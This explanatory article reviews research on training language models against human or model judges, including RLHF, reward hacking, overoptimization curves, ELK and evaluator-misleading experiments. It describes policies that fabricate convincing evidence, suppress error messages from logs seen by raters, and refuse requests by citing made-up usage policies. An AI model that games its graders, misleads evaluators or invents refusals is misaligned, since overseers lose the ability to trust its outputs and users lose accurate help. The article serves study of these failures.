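# Training against human or model judges: how optimization selects convincing answers over correct ones

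## Approval and correctness as training signals

Developers train many AI systems, especially language models, by scoring their outputs and adjusting them to produce more high-scoring outputs. For some tasks, a program can check whether an output is correct. For many others, no such program exists, so the score comes from a judge, which is a person or another model that rates the output. Training then favors whatever the judge approves of, which can include wrong answers.

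OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from joint work with DeepMind, in which people trained simulated robots by watching pairs of short video clips and picking the better one. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth. The task didn't involve language, but it illustrates the problem discussed here. The score depended on the evaluators' limited view, so training produced a behavior that looked right from the camera's position.

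### Where the score comes from

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning on a language model roughly as a loop that samples several answers to each of many questions, shifts the model's parameters towards the answers that scored well, and repeats over the same questions. The model being trained is called the policy because training changes how likely it is to produce each output. If the policy writes eight answers to a question and three score high, the update makes those three, and text like them, somewhat more likely next time. The update uses only the score, so it reinforces a wrong answer as much as a right answer with the same score.

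The most dependable source of a score is an exact check, a procedure that settles by rule whether an output meets a stated condition. Lambert's example is a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code pull the final number out of the response, compare it with 77, and return 1 or 0. For a programming task, the check runs the submitted function on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Training on such scores is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert worked on the paper that coined the term and recalls that the method was first to be called RL with ground truth rewards. The name that stuck covers more cases, since a coding problem can have many correct solutions and still have a test that all of them pass. (A carelessly written test can let a faulty program pass too. That is a leaky test, a defect in the check itself.)

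When the policy explains opportunity cost, the other half of Lambert's contrast, there is no string to compare the answer with, so someone has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate and complete. A human rater is the obvious choice, but people are slow, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they seldom score every output. Instead, developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit a reward model that predicts how people would rate an output, and train the policy against those predictions. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. Making those choices took less than an hour of one evaluator's time, and the reward model replaced the evaluator for most of the robot's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience.

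In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an output is correct, how a human with limited time rates it, and what reward the training run assigns. The reward is two steps removed from correctness because it approximates the human rating, so it inherits the rating's weaknesses and can add some of its own. A policy that exploits a quirk found only in the reward model may produce text that any reader would immediately reject. If the reward model learned the weakness from people, exploiting it can fool them too. Wen and colleagues consider this second outcome more harmful, but also harder for a policy to reach because the policy never observes the human ratings directly.

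The other substitute for a human rater is a model judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to grade outputs. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, introduced the name "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. Anthropic had a model choose the better of two responses, trained a preference model on those choices, and used the preference model's output as the reward. Many later systems use the judge's grade directly as the reward. Cost is one reason for the switch from human raters. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that a model's verdict costs less than a cent.

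Lambert also offers the rule of thumb that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while model feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. If that is right, the difference matters for training because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of scored outputs. A bias pushes scores in the same direction every time, so training that reinforces high-scoring outputs will shift the model in that direction too.

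Developers often give a model judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to mark one by one. Lambert reprints one that accompanies a request for five obscure artifacts to put in a museum exhibit. A program could almost check the first criterion, that the response includes exactly five distinct artifacts, but not the fifth, that the response conveys intrigue and mystery. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it strongly dependent on whoever or whatever does the marking.

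### Why not use exact checks for everything

Most of what people want from AI systems cannot be checked exactly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton list writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research as tasks with no programmatic reward. Even coding, the standard example of a checkable task, is only partly checkable, because tests can show that a program gives the right outputs but not that another engineer could maintain it. Length is a separate obstacle, since an AI agent working on its own can produce millions of tokens (word fragments) in a single attempt at a task, and no human rater can read that quickly enough to supply a training score. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect current models to supply much of the reward for training the next generation.

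Developers already divide tasks this way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades outputs using rubrics. DeepSeek trains the policy's grading along with its other abilities.

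### Ten answers and a hurried grader

A small example fixes the vocabulary. A policy answers ten questions. Six answers are correct and four are wrong, according to an answer key that the grader does not have. The grader is in a hurry and marks them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (6) | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers (4) | 2 | 2 |

Approval is the share of outputs that the judge accepts, here seven in ten, or 70%. Accuracy is the share that are correct by a standard the judge does not control, here 60%. The approval gap is approval minus accuracy, here 10 percentage points. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the judge accepts, here two of four, or 50%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is two of seven.

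The gap between approval and accuracy can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader had accepted only one wrong answer, approval would have equaled accuracy at 60%, even though the grader misjudged two answers out of ten. Careful studies therefore also report the false-positive rate.

Real judges can be lopsided in the same way as this grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, cites a weak model judge that marked scientific answers against rubrics. It had a false-positive rate of 19.8% and wrongly refused credit in only 4.4% of cases. (The standard of comparison was a panel of stronger models, so these figures are themselves a matter of judgment.)

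After training on the hurried grader's marks for a while, the policy answers ten more questions. It again gets six right and four wrong. The grader still accepts five of the right answers, but now it also accepts all four wrong ones. Approval has risen from 70% to 90% while accuracy has stayed at 60%, so the gap between them is 30 points, and the false-positive rate is 100%. Anyone who sees only the grader's marks will conclude that the policy has improved a great deal. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

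This section examines the claim that when a judge accepts some wrong outputs, training a policy for that judge's approval tends to make the policy's errors more convincing, so approval rises more than accuracy does.

Training on approval can still improve correctness. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy trained for 100 steps on a model judge's verdicts, with no answer key in the reward, improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard set of mathematics problems. Training on the answer key raised accuracy to 76.9%, and training on random rewards raised it only to 72.8%, so most of the gain came from the judge's verdicts. Such gains may not last. In the experiments that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, accuracy under a model judge also rose at first, but it peaked early and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising.

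### Hiding the answers from the judge

To see a peak like that, an experimenter needs to know which answers are right. Researchers therefore pick tasks with known answers, even though these tasks don't need a judge, and withhold the answers from the judge and the training reward.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model read each problem and the policy's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favorable votes became the core of the reward. The researchers had a reference answer for every problem but used it only for measurement, to imitate the situation of interest, in which no answer key exists. They reason that anyone with a key would train on it directly instead of using a judge.

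Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses grade-school arithmetic problems and calls the answer key withheld from the judge a "hidden anchor". The judge is reference-free, meaning it grades answers without seeing the correct ones. With the key, it would only have to compare two numbers, and the experiment would no longer test its judgment. As long as the key stays hidden, a rise in approval without a matching rise in accuracy must come from the judge accepting answers it should reject.

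Experimenters can also repeat the training with the answer key as the reward and everything else unchanged. If approval diverges from accuracy when training uses the judge but not when it uses the key, the cause is the judge's verdicts rather than the training algorithm or the choice of problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues all ran such comparisons.

With human judges, the design depends on limiting their time. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens was correct, while showing them the policy's argument for one answer. The answer key came from groups of three to five readers who had no time limit. For programs, evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests, while correctness was determined by a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem. The hurried and unhurried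 readers had the same questions, but the checkability of the answers differed between them. Checkability is how reliably a given judge, with given time and tools, can tell whether an output is correct, so it depends on both the task and the judge.

To study tasks that have no answer key, some researchers train the policy on one judge and grade the results with a stronger model, the "gold" judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this and concedes that its gold judge "is not ground truth". The paper's defense is reasonable as far as it goes. A judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve up or down but cannot make the gold score fall while the training score rises, so when the two scores diverge, something has gone wrong.

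Agreement between the training judge and a gold-standard judge tells us much less than disagreement does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on judges that reason before they grade, and used a larger model as the gold standard. Some of the policies scored very well with both. Their outputs showed that they had learned to refuse the request, cite a made-up usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rewarded this, so the scores alone would have made the run look successful. Such persuasive text would not affect whether an answer matched an answer key.

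Experiments that need an answer key are limited to mathematics, short programs and reading questions, which are not the tasks that make judges necessary. It is hard to say whether this makes judges look better or worse than they are. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge had to rule on the final answer alone. Even after spotting a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem to learn whether the answer was wrong, which is harder than finding the flaw. In this respect, experiments on mathematics may understate how well judges perform. But Kenton and colleagues also warn that where no objective answer exists, a model judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. If so, experiments on mathematics would overstate how well judges perform on those tasks.

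## Why optimizing for approval favors errors the judge misses

With the correct answers hidden from the judge, an experimenter can measure how far approval and accuracy drift apart. The reason to expect a drift in the first place is a short argument:

1. The judge accepts some wrong outputs.
2. The policy sometimes produces such outputs.
3. Training makes whatever the judge accepts more likely.
4. So the wrong outputs that the judge accepts become more common, unless the policy can also produce correct outputs and the judge accepts those more often.

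The argument requires only selection, so it applies even if the policy has no model of the judge and no aim of deceiving it. But each step can fail in practice, and the "unless" in the conclusion is very important.

Judges accept some wrong outputs. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test on 500 competition mathematics problems in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based check on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. One reward model for mathematics erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. A judge's false-positive rate can also depend on which model wrote the answers. The same survey reports that a judge without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers and 17% of a strong model's.

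Whether the policy produces errors that the judge misses depends on the type of error. Any imperfect policy makes plenty of ordinary mistakes, and a judge with a false-positive rate of one third will accept many of them. Stranger outputs, such as text that contains no solution but still gets a passing grade, may be so rare that they never appear during training.

### Splitting approval into two parts

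Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so approval is the sum of two terms:

approval = accuracy × (acceptance rate of correct answers) + (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate)

For the hurried grader in the previous section, this gives 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.7. The formula shows that approval can rise for three reasons, which the judge's score doesn't distinguish. The policy may get more answers right. It may present its correct answers more clearly, so that the judge rejects fewer of them, which is often a real improvement even though accuracy stays the same. Or its wrong answers may become easier to accept.

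Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the approval gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate) − accuracy × (share of correct answers rejected)

The gap is at most 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1 and the subtracted term cannot be negative. Zhou derives this bound and uses it to predict which training runs are at risk. If a policy is right 90% of the time, no judge can overstate its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. If it is right 20% of the time, the gap can be as large as 80 points, and in Zhou's self-play experiment it reached 74. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy mostly fails. A strict judge can still keep the gap small when accuracy is low, but the bound rises if training lowers accuracy.

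### A judge with a slight preference for convincing errors

Suppose a policy's answers to a hard question fall into three types. Correct answers make up 10%, and the judge accepts 95% of them. Convincing wrong answers make up 30%, and the judge accepts 98% of them. The remaining 60% are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of them. The judge handles correct and plainly wrong answers well. Its only serious fault is that it accepts convincing wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones.

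Now let each round of training multiply the share of each type by its acceptance rate, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 100%:

new share = old share × acceptance rate ÷ approval

After the first round, for example, the correct share is 0.10 × 0.95 ÷ 0.449, or about 21%.

| Round | Correct | Convincing but wrong | Plainly wrong | Approval | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
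| Start | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 45% | 39% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 65.5% | 13.4% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 75.0% | 1.6% | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0.0% | 97% | 98% |
| 50 | 6.6% | 93.4% | 0.0% | 98% | 98% |

Accuracy more than doubles at first, because the judge rejects most plain errors and correct answers replace some of them. By the third round almost no plain errors remain, and correct answers, which the judge accepts 95% of the time, slowly lose share to wrong answers that it accepts 98% of the time. Approval rises throughout. Accuracy under Google DeepMind's baseline judge also peaked and then fell, and the example shows that this can happen even if the judge never changes.

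The false-positive rate rises from 39% to 98% because the mix of wrong answers changes, while the judge treats each type of answer as it did at the start. A developer who tested this judge before training would have measured a rate of 39% and might have thought it tolerable.

With the same starting policy, if the judge accepts convincing errors 80% of the time instead of 98%, accuracy reaches 36% after three rounds, passes 50% in the seventh and stands at about 91% after twenty. The type of answer the judge accepts most often determines the long-run outcome, and the size of the margin determines how long it takes. If the judge accepts convincing errors 94% of the time, just below the rate for correct answers, accuracy would eventually approach 100%, but it would need more than a hundred rounds to pass 50%. Over the first three rounds in that case, approval climbs to 94% and accuracy to about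 26%, which would be hard to tell apart from the failing run at 98%.

The policy must also sometimes produce correct answers. If their starting share is zero, multiplying it by any acceptance rate leaves it at zero, even with a perfect judge. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Rate or Fate?*, using a mathematical model of training. They argue that reinforcement learning of this kind reweights the ways of reasoning a policy already has and cannot reliably add new ones. Real training is less rigid than the table because an update made on one question also changes the answers to others, so a policy may pick up a correct method or a convincing error from other questions.

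### Why random mistakes do less harm

Rad and colleagues model group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. They treat it as a form of natural selection among types of answer, much like the table above. Let *p* be the probability of a wrong answer, and let *J* be the acceptance rate of correct answers minus the false-positive rate. In the simplest version of the model, *p* changes at the rate

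dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone decides the direction. When the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, errors die out. When it accepts them equally often, training has no direction, and when it prefers wrong answers, accuracy falls towards zero. A noisy but informative judge only makes learning slower. At *J* = 0.5, for instance, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps. They tested the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python while corrupting the test results at random, and accuracy switched from rising to falling as *J* crossed zero.

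That result is encouraging for anyone who has to use an imperfect judge, and other experiments partly support it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which a policy improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards, it reached 76%. But tolerance for these errors varies between models, and another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

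The problem is the assumption that the judge's error rates stay constant. In the worked example, *J* starts at 0.56, drops to 0.12 after one round, and is slightly below zero after two, which is when accuracy starts to fall. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift and that their equation then gives only the direction of change at each moment. A judge can therefore pass the *J* test before training and fail it later, even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

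*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the question or the output, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, because no other feature of its outputs makes them more likely, so the false-positive rate stays constant. When errors are systematic, the policy can learn to produce a feature that reliably gets incorrect outputs marked as correct.

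To compare random and systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues took an exact check for sums of decimal numbers and added controlled errors to it. With the working check, their policies improved from about 20% to about 90% correct. Random errors, even at rates of 50%, mostly delayed this improvement. When the check instead accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned full reward, which left almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy stalled well below the level reached with the working check.

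Egashira and colleagues also made the check accept any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opener, the policy learned to begin with it and otherwise kept doing the arithmetic, so accuracy leveled off at 64%, according to *Checking the Checkers*. When the word was associated with programming, the policy began to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They explain the difference by whether outputs with the rewarded feature already tend to be better or worse than average. If they tend to be worse, rewarding the feature teaches the policy to answer badly, but if they tend to be better, it only wastes the training signal.

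The check's error rate did not predict the damage. When the check accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies ended up worse, apparently because training now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm, even in extreme cases. When a check rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic with some delay.

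These were deliberate faults in a toy task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the faults in real test suites for programs, which are also persistent rather than random. Persistent faults do not always cause harm. *Checking the Checkers* describes leaky programming tests that inflated the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on other tests, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. To cause harm, an error must also be one that the policy can learn to reproduce. Judges that assess plausibility seem particularly vulnerable to such errors, because a policy can reuse a fluent style or a confident tone from one question to the next.

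### Which flaw training finds first

A judge may have many exploitable flaws, and a training run may find only one of them or none. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes that the outcome depends on "exposure", which is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of outputs per training step gives the number of undeserved rewards the pattern earns per step. If the policy writes 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one. Training should therefore find the more common pattern first, even though the rarer one is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

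Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solved mathematics problems, with seven language models as judges. Although the judges could compare each output with the correct answer, some accepted certain outputs that contained no solution. They studied 14 such patterns and measured each one's exposure before training. On its own, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, and runs that began from a policy without added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The argument's second step therefore did not hold here, and a judge with glaring weaknesses did no visible harm.

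To get any exploitation, the researchers mixed examples of the patterns into a short round of fine-tuning, in different amounts for different patterns. The policy then exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers seeded just two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either accepted less often or produced less often than the other. The pattern with higher exposure was again exploited first in all six. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of exploitation. A judge that was 97.9% accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was developed from was exploited in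 one of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time, compared with about 76% for easy problems. The way GRPO scores answers may explain this. It measures each reward against the others in its group, so a reward counts for more when the rest of the group fails. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit pushed the policy about 2.6 times as hard on hard problems as on easy ones. This effect concerns how strongly training reinforces a false positive once it occurs. It is separate from the approval bound, under which hard problems also leave the most room for a gap.

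Exposure predicts which flaw training exploits first, but not necessarily which one lasts. In four of the six runs with two seeded patterns, training first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. In the worked example, too, starting shares matter a great deal in the early rounds, but acceptance rates determine what survives.

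The study covers one small policy and known patterns whose frequencies were artificially raised, so it doesn't show how often such flaws emerge on their own. It may also be a poor guide to more ordinary convincing mistakes, which occur without seeding. A policy that gets most hard questions wrong produces them from the first step, and if the judge accepts many of them, training often rewards them from the start.

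### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Researchers had measured this rise and fall before language models became common judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far one can optimize against a reward model before quality suffers. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on response pairs labeled by the gold model, then optimized a policy's outputs for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

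They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score *R*, counted from zero at the start:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-*n* sampling involves no training. It draws *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both formulas, α describes the initial improvement and β the decline that eventually reverses it. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then checked that it predicted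 results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so one could optimize against them further before the gold score began to fall.

Random error in the proxy's scores cannot fully explain why the gold scores fell. Suppose the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Picking high scorers would then select partly for quality and partly for luck, so an output that scored two points above average would, on average, be one point better in true quality. The proxy would overstate the gain, but more optimization would still improve quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its errors can be systematic. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of its training examples, and then keep rewarding length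 after it has stopped helping.

Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much preference data helps. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

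√(min(log M, K))

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit, so optimizing further than the data supports gains nothing and risks a decline. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Taken literally, doubling the achievable gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 and found that the square root of the logarithm fitted the best gold scores closely, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm did almost as well.

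All this work treats the gold model, or another model's preferences, as the truth. It measures what happens when a reward model's scores diverge from the rater's judgments, but not what happens when the rater is wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, citing the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. More comparisons would not have helped in that case, because a reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly would also have scored the trick highly.

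### What is true and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People cannot follow its complicated plans, so they judge each plan by what the camera is predicted to show. Some plans protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the picture looks the same.

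The system accurately predicts what the camera will show even when a plan involves tampering, so its internal computation must contain information about the tampering. The natural remedy is to train a "reporter", a component that reads this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would supply the training answers for situations simple enough that they can be sure what happened.

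Two different reporters could do well in that training. A direct translator puts what the system has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. In Christiano and colleagues' words, the first gives what the human "should believe" and the second what the human "would believe". If the people labeling the examples are always right, the two give identical answers and the training data cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the people are fooled, which is when the reporter is needed.

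When training rewards agreement with the labels, mistakes in the labels break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator in the simulator's favor. If people mislabel 2% of the training examples, the direct translator disagrees with the labels on those examples and scores 98%, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%. More data labeled by the same people would favor the simulator more reliably.

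This is a thought experiment about the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would produce a human simulator. They say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. Simulating a person's reasoning might be harder to learn than reading off an answer the system has already computed. A simulator might also be detectable. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later post on proposed solutions, discusses recognizing one by its resemblance to a model known to predict human behavior. But the point about labels does not depend on how likely a simulator is. If the score is agreement with a fallible person, copying that person's errors earns the highest possible score. A policy can move toward that score without simulating anyone, as it did in the worked example by making convincing errors.

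### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this concern for RLHF. In its model, the policy acts with full knowledge, but the human rater sees only part of what happens. The rater forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer the course of events that seems better given that belief. This is a generous assumption, since it makes the rater's choices sensible apart from the limited view. Standard RLHF fits a reward to those choices as though the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good events look to the rater, and training maximizes that.

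Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the policy that looks best to a rater can be worse than the policy that is actually best. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better because the rater overestimates its results more than they would overestimate the best policy's results. In *overjustification*, the policy makes the rater underestimate its results less, but gets worse results by doing so. For example, a student overjustifies if they spend a whole meeting proving to their supervisor how much work they did and leave no time to plan the next steps.

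The theorem states that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happens, and the best-looking policy is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy is not best-looking, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults. The reason is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the difference between its apparent and true value is larger. The judge must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

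In the main example, an agent installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the agent might never have tried to install it, or the installation might have failed and the agent hid the error. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, a log with no message looks better than one with an error, and training teaches the agent to suppress errors. If the person is suspicious enough, this incentive disappears. But in a companion example, the person doubts that a missing message means success, so the agent learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. In simulations, the agent's behavior switched at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted.

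These are tiny artificial problems with simulated raters, and the theorem describes perfect optimization, which real training does not reach. It also assumes that the rater does not know how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner with exact knowledge of the policy's behavior would not be misled on average, because they would discount a clean log from an agent that hides its errors. Human raters rarely know this much, and the policy keeps changing as they rate it.

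Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and would infer from it. The standard method failed in all four small tests, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value they place on the two outcomes, and no number of further ratings can separate the two values.

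## Wrong answers that human raters approve

Lang and colleagues used simulations to show how raters with a limited view can favor the wrong policy. To test whether training has this effect on real people, Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to judge the answers a policy gave, before and after RLHF, to questions about long passages. After RLHF, evaluators approved more answers and accepted far more of the wrong ones, but accuracy hardly changed. Other researchers later found serious problems in the training setup that change how to interpret this result.

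### The reading experiment

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to pick an option and argue for it. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned it on 531 sample answers with arguments, and then ran reinforcement learning on 8,525 questions.

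They did this twice, with different reward models. One was task-specific and was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The other was general and was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies. Developers widely use such data, so the general reward model is closer to ordinary practice.

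Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a practice round, dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with any argument the policy produced. The evaluators could consult the passage during their three minutes, and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They rated on a five-step scale how confident they were that the policy was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the answers came from the trained or the untrained policy, and nobody saw the same question twice.

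| | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on the roughly 100 of the 250 questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the policy must have picked the same wrong option both times. Only the argument differed, so the rise of about 24 points is a fairly clean measure of how much more persuasive the arguments became.

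The evaluators' error rate was already above 40% before reinforcement learning, where random guessing would give 50%. After the language model was trained on the task-specific reward model, their error rate rose above 50%.

The approval rate also understates how much evaluators' errors increased in that run, because wrong acceptances raise approval and wrong rejections lower it, while both raise the error rate. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the figures imply that wrongly accepted answers grew by 10.8 points as a share of all answers and wrongly rejected ones by 4.8, so evaluators had also become worse at recognizing correct answers. With the general reward model, the same arithmetic gives an 8.4-point rise in wrong acceptances and a 1-point fall in wrong rejections.

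Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the policy, so they didn't put in less effort, at least as measured by time. They also became surer of their mistakes, giving more wrong answers a confidence of 100%.

### What the evaluators fell for

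Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out why the trained policy's arguments convinced them. The untrained policy also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, whereas the trained policy's inventions looked like real evidence. On a question about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, the trained policy supported the wrong option with a made-up quotation full of statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

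Real quotations could mislead as well. In a science-fiction story, the beings called Belphins are robots, but both versions of the policy said they were an alien race and quoted lines from the story in support. An evaluator pointed out that the untrained policy's quotation didn't support its claim. The trained policy picked lines that seemed to fit, and its evaluator wrote that the argument "provides the evidence needed". The quoted lines were in the story, so checking that they appeared there would not have exposed the error.

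Training also removed some of the visible signs of a bad argument. In one case, the untrained policy argued at length for one option and then defended the other, which the evaluator noticed. The trained policy stuck to its answer but confused cause and effect, a mistake that was harder to spot. These are selected examples, and Wen and colleagues did not count how often each pattern occurred, but the examples fit the idea that selection acts on whatever the judge notices. A policy that stops contradicting itself looks better and often is better, but it can still argue consistently for a wrong answer.

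As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the policy with a reward that depended only on whether its answer was correct, then had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the reward models, but human approval barely increased. The reward did not encourage good explanations, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer comparing the policies by human approval would therefore have preferred those trained with reward models, which misled people, over the one that had become more accurate.

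### The missing stories

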